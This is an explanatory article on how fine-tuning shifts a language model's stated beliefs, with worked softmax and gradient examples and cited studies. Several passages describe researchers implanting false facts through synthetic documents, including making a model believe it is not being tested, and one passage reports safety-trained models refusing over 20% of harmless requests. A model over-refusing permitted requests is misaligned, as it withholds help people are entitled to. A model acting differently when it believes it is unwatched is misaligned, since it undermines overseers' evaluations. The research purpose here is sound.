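# How fine-tuning gradually changes a language model's stated beliefs, and why earlier knowledge resists being overwritten

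## What does it mean for a model to state a belief, and what does fine-tuning change?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a vast collection of documents, from which it learns grammar, styles of writing and many facts. They often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller collection, to turn it into a chatbot, adapt it to medicine or law, or bring it up to date. Fine-tuning can change the model's answers to factual questions. Some answers change after a little fine-tuning, while others stay the same even after a lot. A few become wrong even though the new documents don't cover their subject.

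A developer who wants to correct one outdated fact needs to know whether the correction will hold and what else it will change. Safety researchers, by contrast, sometimes plant false facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the example of making a model believe, during a safety test, that nobody is testing it.

Suppose a model gives 350 °F (177 °C), the usual advice, as the temperature for baking a cake. Researchers then train it further on documents that give 450 °F (232 °C) as the standard temperature. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports implanting this false fact in a real model. To understand what happens to the old answer, we first need to know where a model's answers come from.

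### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

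To turn these probabilities into an answer, software around the network has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow in about a third of runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 doesn't change the probabilities, while 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

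Suppose that the cake model, partway through its training on the new documents, puts a probability of 0.55 on "350" and 0.40 on "450" (treating each number as a single token). Greedy decoding always returns 350, while sampling at temperature 1 returns 450 about 40% of the time. The greedy answers are the same as those of a model that puts 0.99 on "350", and they won't change until "450" becomes more likely than "350".

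Most answers are several tokens long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and checkpoints

The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers set during pretraining. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. At each position in a document, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that comes next and computes its negative logarithm, called the cross-entropy loss. If the next token is "350" and the model gave it a probability of 0.80, the loss is 0.22. If the model gave it 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Gradient descent then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of text. Each such adjustment is called a training step.

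Nobody labels sentences as true in this process. The network stores facts because they help with prediction. For example, a network that has stored who wrote *A Room of One's Own* will better predict the text of pages about Virginia Woolf. But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the procedure cannot ensure that the text a model generates is correct. The loss is calculated the same way for a document that wrongly gives 450 °F as the temperature for baking cakes as for any other text.

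Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, in the simplest case with the same loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with the responses developers want, and training on them teaches a text predictor to act as an assistant. In continual pretraining, the data are plain documents, and training proceeds as if they had been added to the end of the pretraining data. Synthetic document fine-tuning is a kind of continual pretraining. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a chosen claim for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. The cake model learned its 450 °F figure from documents like these.

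Fine-tuning methods also differ in which weights they change. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A of rank 16 together hold about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported a 10,000-fold cut in the number of trainable weights for GPT-3. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold.

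B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model, and removing BA afterwards restores that model. While BA is in place, however, every answer comes from W′, and BA can prevent the LoRA-trained model from using old facts that W alone would produce.

Changing the weights also differs from putting a claim in the prompt. If a user tells a chatbot that cakes bake at 450 °F, the claim becomes part of the text the network uses to make its next prediction, and the effect ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, and the changed network then handles every later user's questions, including those about other subjects.

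A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from one moment in training. Researchers can ask each checkpoint the same question and track the answer through training. The Allen Institute for AI saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) uses 267 checkpoints that the institute released for a single model. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter than pretraining, so researchers need checkpoints at closer intervals to see an answer as it changes.

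### Why researchers speak of beliefs

A model's stated belief, which we track from one checkpoint to the next, is the answer it tends to give to a factual question, described by the probabilities it assigns to the competing answers. Halfway through its training, the cake model assigns a probability of 0.55 to 350 °F and 0.40 to 450 °F. A stated belief is a disposition, so the model has it even when no one is asking, just as a glass on a shelf is still fragile.

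The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, whether or not they are thinking about it at the time. On dispositional accounts, having that attitude means being disposed to act, think or feel in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether AI agents have beliefs and desires, cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. For example, a baker who wants a good cake and believes it should bake at 450 °F sets the oven to 450. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) adds dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences, so the baker might also be surprised by a recipe that calls for 350.

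A stated belief requires much less than any of these. It is only the disposition to answer "450 °F", which a model could have without using that figure for anything else. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks the word "belief" is misleading when applied to the bare network, which maps text to probabilities and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He accepts loose talk of a chatbot's beliefs as shorthand for what its weights predispose it to output after a given prompt. He would drop the caveats only gradually, as systems become able to observe the world and revise their answers to fit what they find.

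Most experimenters stipulate what they mean by belief. When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it did. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had already acknowledged that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, but argued that many strict definitions would also rule out beliefs that people really hold. "Knowledge" would be an awkward substitute because people can believe false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F, but cannot know them.

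*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether "belief" is a useful word for describing models. It uses 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 different prompts about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the responses to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, it explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-out responses. For weaker models, it explained much less. The test doesn't address whether models have minds, and its cases are uncertain judgments rather than textbook facts like a baking temperature. Still, the results give a reason to distrust any single prompt as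 a measure of what a small model "believes", and small models are common in fine-tuning research because they are cheap to train.

### Three ways to measure a stated belief

The most direct method is to ask the question many times at temperature 1, as a user would, and count the answers. Since the answers are free text, a second language model often grades them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses per question and calculated the share that were correct, excluding any that their grader could not mark as correct or incorrect. Counting measures the behaviour that users will see, but it is coarse. An answer with a probability of 0.05 will not appear in eight draws about two times out of three.

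Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can skip the draws and compare two answers directly:

log-likelihood gap = log P(350 | question) − log P(450 | question)

The gap is positive while the old answer is more probable, and the belief flip is the point in training where the gap falls below zero. If the old answer has a probability of 0.55 and the new one 0.40, the gap is 0.32. Measuring the gap reveals changes that counting sampled answers would miss. If training raises the probability of "450" from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the gap shrinks by about 4.6, but a hundred sampled answers would contain perhaps one "450".

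This measure is precise, but it depends on wording. "450" and "450 degrees Fahrenheit" can mean the same thing in a recipe, but the model gives the longer string a lower probability because each added token multiplies in another number below one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore also includes a version normalised for length. The gap also ignores every answer outside the pair, so it can be large even when the model would reply with something else. Averaging over several phrasings makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Sutradhar and Roger compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after a named entity, across three wordings and three system prompts, to test whether training had damaged a model's ability to tell what exists.

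The third method uses the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as the model processes a sentence. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, on the activations for statements already known to be true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. They counted a belief as implanted when the probe classified the new claim as true and the old one as false. Probes are useful because training can teach a model to assert a claim without changing how the network represents it, and questioning alone would not reveal the difference.

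A probe finds whatever pattern separates the statements in its training set, and that pattern may not be truth. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a probe may distinguish implanted facts from genuine ones by some trace of the training process, which would not show that the model disbelieves the implanted facts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal pattern a belief. The pattern should be accurate, coherent across related claims and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. The paper also acknowledges that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation.

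The three methods can disagree about one checkpoint. The numbers in the following case are invented.

| Measurement | Question or statement | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sampled answers | "What should I set the oven to for a sponge cake?" | 58 give 450, 34 give 350, 8 give neither | The new answer has won |
| Log-likelihood gap | "Cakes are normally baked at …" | 0.48 for "350", 0.32 for "450", a gap of 0.41 | The old answer still leads |
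| Truth probe | Each claim as a separate statement | 350 °F scores 0.85 for truth, 450 °F scores 0.70 | Both claims count as true |

If the researchers had sampled continuations of the second prompt, the counts would have matched the probabilities, apart from random variation, because sampling at temperature 1 draws from those probabilities. The results conflict because the prompts differ. The belief has flipped for a chat question but not yet for a sentence that reads like an old recipe page. The probe scores each statement separately, so its two results need not add up to one. Reporting any one of these rows as "the model's belief" would mislead readers.

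Gekhman and colleagues describe a real case in which nobody had tried to change the fact. They asked the model Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The model's probability of answering "BMW" was 0.76, and of answering "Volvo" 0.012. When asked to judge proposed answers instead, it scored "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, at 0.98. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above every wrong one.

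### Four outcomes that look alike

When a fine-tuning run ends and a question gets an unexpected answer, at least four different things may have happened.

The model may have updated the fact, which for the cake model means that 450 °F is now the more probable answer across many phrasings, including ones that do not echo the training documents. Or it may have failed to learn the fact. A model that completes a sentence from those documents with "450" but answers 350 to every ordinary question has only memorised a string. A model whose gap has narrowed from 6 to 1 has also not learned the fact, although more training might be enough.

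Forgetting is the loss of a fact that the new documents never mention. For example, a model might name Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own* before training on documents about cakes, and name someone else afterwards. Researchers can detect this only if they asked the question before training, because a wrong answer afterwards could also mean that the model never had the fact.

Finally, a fact may be hidden, meaning that the model answers wrongly although its weights store what it needs to answer correctly. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can supply it in at least one context that resembles the original, such as the source passage cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model answers correctly under every phrasing and in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not name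 the band that played its first gig at that club. By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Hidden facts are therefore common even before fine-tuning on a new claim, so a wrong answer afterwards is weak evidence that fine-tuning hid anything unless the model answered the same question correctly before.

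An accuracy score doesn't distinguish forgetting from hiding, because in both cases the model stops giving the correct answer. A forgotten fact has to be taught again, but a different prompt or a little unrelated training may bring back a hidden one. Hiding can also look like a failure to learn, if the model has stored 450 °F but doesn't give it when asked. It can also accompany a successful update, since a model that reliably answers 450 °F may still store 350 °F. Counting its answers to the plain question won't show whether it does.

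## How does training on the next word move a model from one answer to another?

Each training step slightly changes the scores behind a model's answers. When the cake model trains on a document that gives 450 °F as the standard temperature, the score of "450" goes up and the score of "350" goes down. The size of each change depends on the probability the model already gives each number, so a near-certain answer takes longer to replace, and the replacement can look sudden even when the probabilities change smoothly.

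### The push on each score

Researchers call the scores logits. If z_i is the logit of token i and p_i its probability, softmax gives

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

When token k comes next in the training text, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_k = −z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

To find how the loss responds to each logit, we differentiate the two parts separately. The first part, −z_k, contributes −1 for token k and nothing for any other token. The second contributes exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_i. Together they give

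∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

where the target t_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so if we could adjust the logits directly, each one would change by η(t_i − p_i), where η is the learning rate, a constant that sets the size of the step.

After the opening "So long and thanks for", the model's probabilities were 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the training text continues with "the", the push is +0.67 on "the", −0.44 on "all", −0.15 on "your" and −0.08 on "that". The pushes add up to zero, and the most probable wrong word gets the strongest downward push. All the pushes shrink toward zero as the probability of "the" approaches 1.

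### A worked example with two answers

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the cake model has only two possible answers, "350" with a probability of 0.99 and "450" with a probability of 0.01. Every training example gives 450, and each step changes both logits directly with a learning rate of 0.25.

The first step raises the logit of "450" by 0.25 × 0.99, or about 0.25, and lowers the logit of "350" by the same amount. For single-token answers, the log-likelihood gap equals the difference between the two logits because the softmax denominators cancel, so the gap shrinks by about 0.5, from 4.60 to 4.10. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

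| Step | Probability of "450" | Log-likelihood gap | Greedy answer | Expected number of "450" answers in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 350 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2.18 | 350 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 350 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 350 | 8.8 |
| 11 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 450 | 10.2 |
| 15 | 0.70 | −0.86 | 450 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 0.81 | −1.47 | 450 | 16.3 |

The model's preferred answer changes to "450" at step 11. The gap between the logits of the old answer and "450" shrinks at an almost constant rate at first, but the probability of "450" rises by only 0.09 in the first five steps and by 0.34 in the next five. The difference comes from softmax, which converts logits to probabilities. When the gap is large, even a big change in the logits barely alters the probabilities.

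If "350" starts at 0.9999 instead, the flip comes at step 21. After ten steps the probability of "450" is still only about 0.014. Starting points of 0.9 and 0.999 give flips at steps 6 and 16. These starting points are evenly spaced when we express them as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which here equals the initial gap. Each extra nine makes the odds about ten times longer, adds about 2.3 to the log-odds and costs about five more steps. For small steps, the number needed is roughly

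(initial log-odds + 1) / 2η

Resistance in this example therefore grows with the log-odds of the old answer, and the probability itself is a poor guide to it. An answer with a starting probability of 0.9999 takes almost twice as many steps to overturn as one that starts at 0.99, even though twenty sampled answers would usually look the same in both cases. Researchers can test this prediction on real models by comparing facts with different starting probabilities.

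### Why a smooth change can look sudden

Between steps 10 and 11, the probability of "450" rises from 0.44 to 0.51. Greedy decoding turns this small change into a complete switch in the model's answer. It also hides the much larger change during the first ten steps, when the loss on the new answer fell from 4.6 to 0.8.

Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.1, the software multiplies the gap by ten before it draws a token, so the chance of drawing "450" would be 9% at step 10, 61% at step 11 and 95% at step 12.

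At temperature 1, the model gives mixed answers for much of the run. A user who asks the same question twice at step 8 might get 350 and then 450, because the model assigns a substantial probability to each.

Researchers could see this middle period by counting sampled answers, but small samples are noisy. The standard error of a sampled share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples. With 20 samples and a true probability of 0.3, it is about 0.10, so the count could easily fall anywhere from 2 to 10. Between steps 8 and 9, the true probability of "450" rises from 0.29 to 0.37, but if researchers drew 20 answers at each step, the count would go down about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 525 samples. A jagged curve across checkpoints may therefore be due to sampling rather than training.

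Sharp jumps can also appear in measures that use the model's full probabilities. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained five models on ten sentences whose correct ending has a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". After each training step, they calculated a score that combines the output probabilities with the similarity between the tokens' vectors. The score jumped in a single step on several sentences.

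Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attributed the jumps to the softmax output rather than to a sudden rearrangement of the token vectors, similar to a phase transition in physics, because the jumps also occurred under LoRA training that left those vectors unchanged. The experiment used ten hand-picked sentences, so it cannot establish how common such jumps are, but it does show that a measurement can change suddenly without a sudden reorganisation of what the model has stored.

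### What happens when the documents disagree

So far, every training example has given the new answer. Suppose instead that a share r of the statements give 450 and the rest give 350, with nothing in the surrounding text to indicate which number is coming. If the model gives "450" a probability q, its average loss is

L(q) = −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

The slope of this function is

dL/dq = −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q)

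Setting the slope to zero gives r(1 − q) = q(1 − r), which simplifies to q = r. The second derivative, r/q² + (1 − r)/(1 − q)², is always positive, so this is the only minimum. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for the claim matches the claim's share of the training statements.

The pushes on the logits lead to the same result. A statement that gives 450 pushes the logit of "450" up by 1 − q, and a statement that gives 350 pushes it down by q. The average push is r(1 − q) − (1 − r)q = r − q, so it is upward when q is below r, downward when q is above r, and zero when they are equal.

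If 30% of the statements give 450, training moves the model towards a probability of 0.30, where the average loss is 0.61. A model that kept its original probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 1.39. Training on mixed evidence teaches the model a mixture of answers, and longer training on the same documents won't make it switch to 450. The model at step 8 of the earlier example has almost the same probability but is still moving towards 450, so a single checkpoint isn't enough to tell an unfinished update from a finished one on mixed evidence.

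The proof gives the end point of training but not the time needed to reach it. The loss doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so the probability that minimizes it is the same for a true claim and a false one that have the same share of the statements.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether real networks behave this way. He trained models from scratch, so no earlier belief could favour either answer, on 5,000 mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the probability, counting every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%.

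When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones received between 43.5 and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to length, because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3%. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59%, while the smallest, with 3.5 million, gave them only 18.6%. Krestnikov attributes part of the low figure to small models spreading probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. A different consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception, with the correct solutions receiving 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest.

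Frequency matching is thus a good first approximation for the largest of these models, though it is off by up to about nine percentage points, and a poor one for the smallest. The test used small models and mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about facts such as baking temperatures. But it gives little reason to expect next-token training to discount a false claim merely because it is false, if the documents state it consistently, as they do in synthetic document fine-tuning.

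Random errors also allow an answer to be the most probable without most of the evidence supporting it. Suppose half of the documents give 350 and the other half are split equally among ten wrong temperatures. A model that matches these frequencies gives "350" a probability of 0.5 and each wrong number 0.05. Greedy decoding then returns 350 every time, which could look like a preference for the truth. In Krestnikov's experiment, the correct solution's share rose from 59% to 77.6% when it was compared only with the one random error that had appeared in training.

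The surrounding text often does give a clue, contrary to the assumption above. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event definitely happened or definitely did not. It found that about 2% of the mentions described events that definitely did not happen, and that two such mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can lower its loss by using clues like these, so the value of r that matters is the claim's share of the statements in similar contexts. If only trade magazines give 450 °F, the model can learn to answer 450 in text that resembles a trade magazine and 350 everywhere else.

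### How one example changes the answer to another question

A user is unlikely to repeat a sentence from the training documents word for word. For an update to be useful, training on "The standard temperature for cakes is 450 °F" must also change the answer to "What should I set the oven to for a sponge cake?", preferably without changing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this effect into three factors. For one training step on an example u, the change in the log-probabilities of the answers to another question o is approximately

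Δ log p(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

It is easiest to read the factors from right to left.

G is the gap between prediction and target on the training example, p_i − t_i as before. It sets the direction and strength of the push. If the model gives "350" a probability of 0.99 and "450" a probability of 0.01 on the training sentence, G is 0.99 for "350" and −0.99 for "450".

K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far a change made for the training sentence carries over to the other question. To calculate it, researchers find how each logit for the sentence responds to every weight in the network, do the same for the question, and multiply the two sets of responses together. K is large if the same weights matter in the same way for both, but if the two depend on different weights, K is near zero and the question's answer barely moves. K is a large matrix, but we can picture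 it as a single number, the fraction of the push that carries over.

The term A accounts for the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by the same amount would not change the probabilities. A therefore subtracts the average change from the change in each logit, weighting that average by the model's current probabilities for the question.

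Suppose the model gives the sponge-cake question probabilities of 0.90 for "350" and 0.10 for "450", and K transfers 60% of the push to this question. With a learning rate of 0.25, the logit of "450" rises by 0.149 and that of "350" falls by the same amount. The average of these changes, weighted by the two probabilities, is −0.119. Subtracting this average from each logit's change gives the change in log-probability, which is a rise of 0.267 for "450" and a fall of 0.030 for "350". The probability of "450" therefore goes from 0.10 to about 0.13, although the model has not trained on this question. For the question about Virginia Woolf, K might be close to zero, and the answer would stay the same.

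Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates K with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 makes the network more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar, but has almost no effect on its answer for a 0.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests. The models then also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. An estimate of K between the harmful requests and the harmless ones that sounded dangerous stayed high throughout training. When Lu and colleagues first trained the network to represent the two kinds of request differently, later safety training produced fewer unnecessary refusals. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that refusals spread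 because the network represents the two kinds of request similarly.

Ren and Sutherland also extended their formula to answers of several tokens by adding up the effects of every token in the training response. They then fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts and responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the probabilities of other responses to 500 of those prompts.

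The responses used in training became steadily more probable. Rephrased versions, which the models never saw, became more probable at first and then less. Scrambled versions, with the same words in random order, became less probable from the start. The formula accounts for all three patterns. Through K, training also raises the probability of responses similar to the target, but this effect weakens as the model learns the target and G shrinks. Meanwhile, the rising probability of the target leaves less for everything else. Scrambled versions are so unlike the target that the effect barely raises their probability, even at the start.

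Training also made the correct answer to one question more probable as an answer to a different question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material it learned for another. This remains a hypothesis, because the measurement shows only that the probability rose and doesn't establish that the models went on to give such answers.

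Texts can also be similar inside a network without being similar in meaning. Training on one response written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, even ones that had little to do with it. A language model writes the documents for synthetic document fine-tuning, so some of their effect may likewise come from their shared style rather than the claim they repeat.

The formula describes one small step. To draw conclusions about a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative strength of K between different examples stays fairly stable. They checked this directly for the digit network. For language models, the full calculation required too much computation, so they relied on an indirect estimate based on observed changes in probability.

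### Why pushing an answer down can strengthen the favourite

In the training described so far, an answer loses probability only because another one gains it. Some other methods lower an answer's probability directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Some methods for removing knowledge reverse the sign of the usual update, so training raises the loss on the unwanted text.

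With the sign reversed, the logit of the unwanted answer falls by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and every other answer's logit rises by η times that answer's probability. The logit of the most probable alternative therefore rises the most. Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect.

Suppose the cake model considers four temperatures and we train it to give "450", which is already unlikely, a lower probability. The table again uses a learning rate of 0.25 on freely adjustable logits.

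| Answer | Before | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.967 |
| 325 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| 375 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 450 (pushed down) | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

After five steps, the probability of "350" has risen by 0.067. Only 0.009 of that came from "450", and the rest came from "325" and "375", which nobody had tried to suppress. Their logits rose slightly, but the logit of "350" rose much more, so their probabilities fell.

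Ren explains this through the softmax denominator. An answer becomes less probable when its own logit falls or when the denominator grows. The reversed update lowers the answer's logit and also raises the largest logit, which is the most efficient way to increase the denominator because the exponential function is steepest there.

The effect also depends on the loss. In *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), the update lowers the unwanted answer's probability instead of its logarithm, so each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its own probability multiplied by that of the unwanted answer. The most probable alternative still gains most, but the push fades as the unwanted answer becomes rare. With the logarithm, the downward push gets slightly stronger as the answer becomes rarer, so training keeps pushing its probability down even when it is already close to zero.

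For this simple model, Ren and Sutherland prove that the unwanted answer always becomes less probable and that the most probable of the other answers always becomes more probable. Whether the rest gain or lose depends on the starting distribution. They demonstrated this with a small classifier that had 50 possible outputs. When all the outputs were about equally likely, lowering the probability of one spread the lost probability evenly over the others. When a few outputs were more likely than the rest, lowering the probability of the top one raised the others in that group. When they instead lowered an output with a probability of about one in 100,000, the most likely output gained and all the others fell, including the next most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and, because the classifier involves no language, also attributes the effect to softmax combined with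 reversed updates.

The same pattern appeared when Ren and Sutherland trained language models with DPO. Nearly every response they tracked became less probable, eventually including the preferred ones. The tokens that were already most probable gained, and their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. As a test, they first fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. This weakened the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, this model's responses beat the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

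DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. Ren shows that this upward push cancels the squeezing in a single step if it is as strong as the downward push and applies to the same context. But the two responses share a context only until their first different word. After that, the pushes apply to different contexts and no longer cancel, so squeezing can build up over the rest of the responses.

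Because of the squeezing effect, suppressing an old answer doesn't necessarily teach the model the new one. In the four-answer example, lowering the probability of "350" would most increase the probability of "325", the next most probable answer, rather than that of the new answer, "450".

### What the two-answer example leaves out

The worked examples adjust each logit directly, but real training can only adjust weights, and every weight affects many logits. The last layer computes each token's logit by multiplying an internal vector, the hidden state, by that token's vector. To raise the logit of "450", training can move the hidden state towards the vector for "450", but this also raises the logit of any token whose vector points in a similar direction.

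Prakash and Dontabhaktuni calculated how much this slows learning. While neither answer dominates, the difference between two logits grows at a rate of about η(1 − G), where G is the similarity between the two tokens' vectors (not the G in Ren and Sutherland's formula). For "longing" and "yearning", whose similarity is about 0.85, the rate is 0.15η. For a pair with a similarity of 0.30, it is 0.70η, almost five times as fast. Two pairs of answers with the same initial gap can therefore take very different numbers of training steps to switch order.

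In some of the experimental runs, the loss fell and the correct word became more probable but never overtook its near-synonym. The two-answer example can't reproduce this failure, because with enough steps the new answer always becomes more probable than the old one. Temperatures such as "350" and "450" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors may also be close together, although the experiments did not include numbers.

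The hidden state is also much smaller than the vocabulary, with perhaps a few thousand numbers compared with tens of thousands of tokens or more. The pushes on the logits have to pass through this narrow layer to reach the rest of the network, and they lose some information on the way. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the narrow layer therefore hinders training, in addition to limiting which probabilities a model can express.

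Most training programs also use an optimiser such as Adam instead of applying the plain gradient. Adam rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients, so doubling the gradient need not double the step. Real models learn from many examples at once, often with a learning rate that changes during the run. The counts of 11 and 21 steps therefore can't be used to predict how many steps a real model would need.

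The average loss is harder to interpret when an answer spans several tokens. Suppose a model reads numbers one digit at a time, so "350" is "3", "5", "0" and "450" is "4", "5", "0". The choice between them depends almost entirely on the first digit. Training on "450" also teaches the model to write "5" and "0" after "4", which lowers the average loss without making the model more likely to begin with "4".

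## Do answers change gradually or suddenly from checkpoint to checkpoint?

In the two-answer example, the log-likelihood gap shrinks a little at every step, but the greedy answer switches all at once. Some experiments on real models produce smooth curves, while in others a model keeps giving the old answer for a long stretch of training and then gives the new one at the next checkpoint. Much of the difference comes from what researchers measure and how often.

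### Training on false versions of familiar facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on documents about 52 familiar facts. For each fact, GPT-5 proposed a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France or a tiger for the fastest animal, which the researchers checked by hand. The documents were written as social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum threads and academic prose. In separate runs, 10, 50, 90 or 100% of the documents gave the wrong answer. Each run made one pass through its documents, in about 12,000 steps.

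At each checkpoint, Churina and colleagues calculated the log-likelihood gap between the true and false answers. They also let the models answer freely and sorted the responses into correct, false and ambiguous. Ambiguous responses, which matched neither answer, made up about 25 to 35% of the total regardless of the share of false documents.

The last two columns of this table, which are not from the paper, compare a rough estimate of the share of unambiguous answers that are false with the share predicted by frequency matching. Frequency matching is the hypothesis that a claim's probability ends up equal to its share of the training statements.

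| Share of false documents | False answers, as a share of all answers | False answers, as a share of unambiguous answers | Frequency-matching prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–14% | 10% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 36–51% | 50% |
| 90% and 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | 73–98% | 90% and 100% |

The lower end of each estimate assumes that 25% of answers were ambiguous, and the upper end assumes 35%. In their abstract, Churina and colleagues give a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50 to 100% false documents, but this holds only from 90% upwards. Their result for 50% is 27 to 33%.

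The estimates fit the prediction fairly well, except that they fall short of 100% when every document is false. But the prediction is about probabilities, and very different probabilities can produce the same number of false answers. If a model answers 8% of questions falsely, it may give every false answer a probability of 0.08 and sample accordingly, or it may have switched completely on about four of the 52 facts and kept its earlier answers on the other 48.

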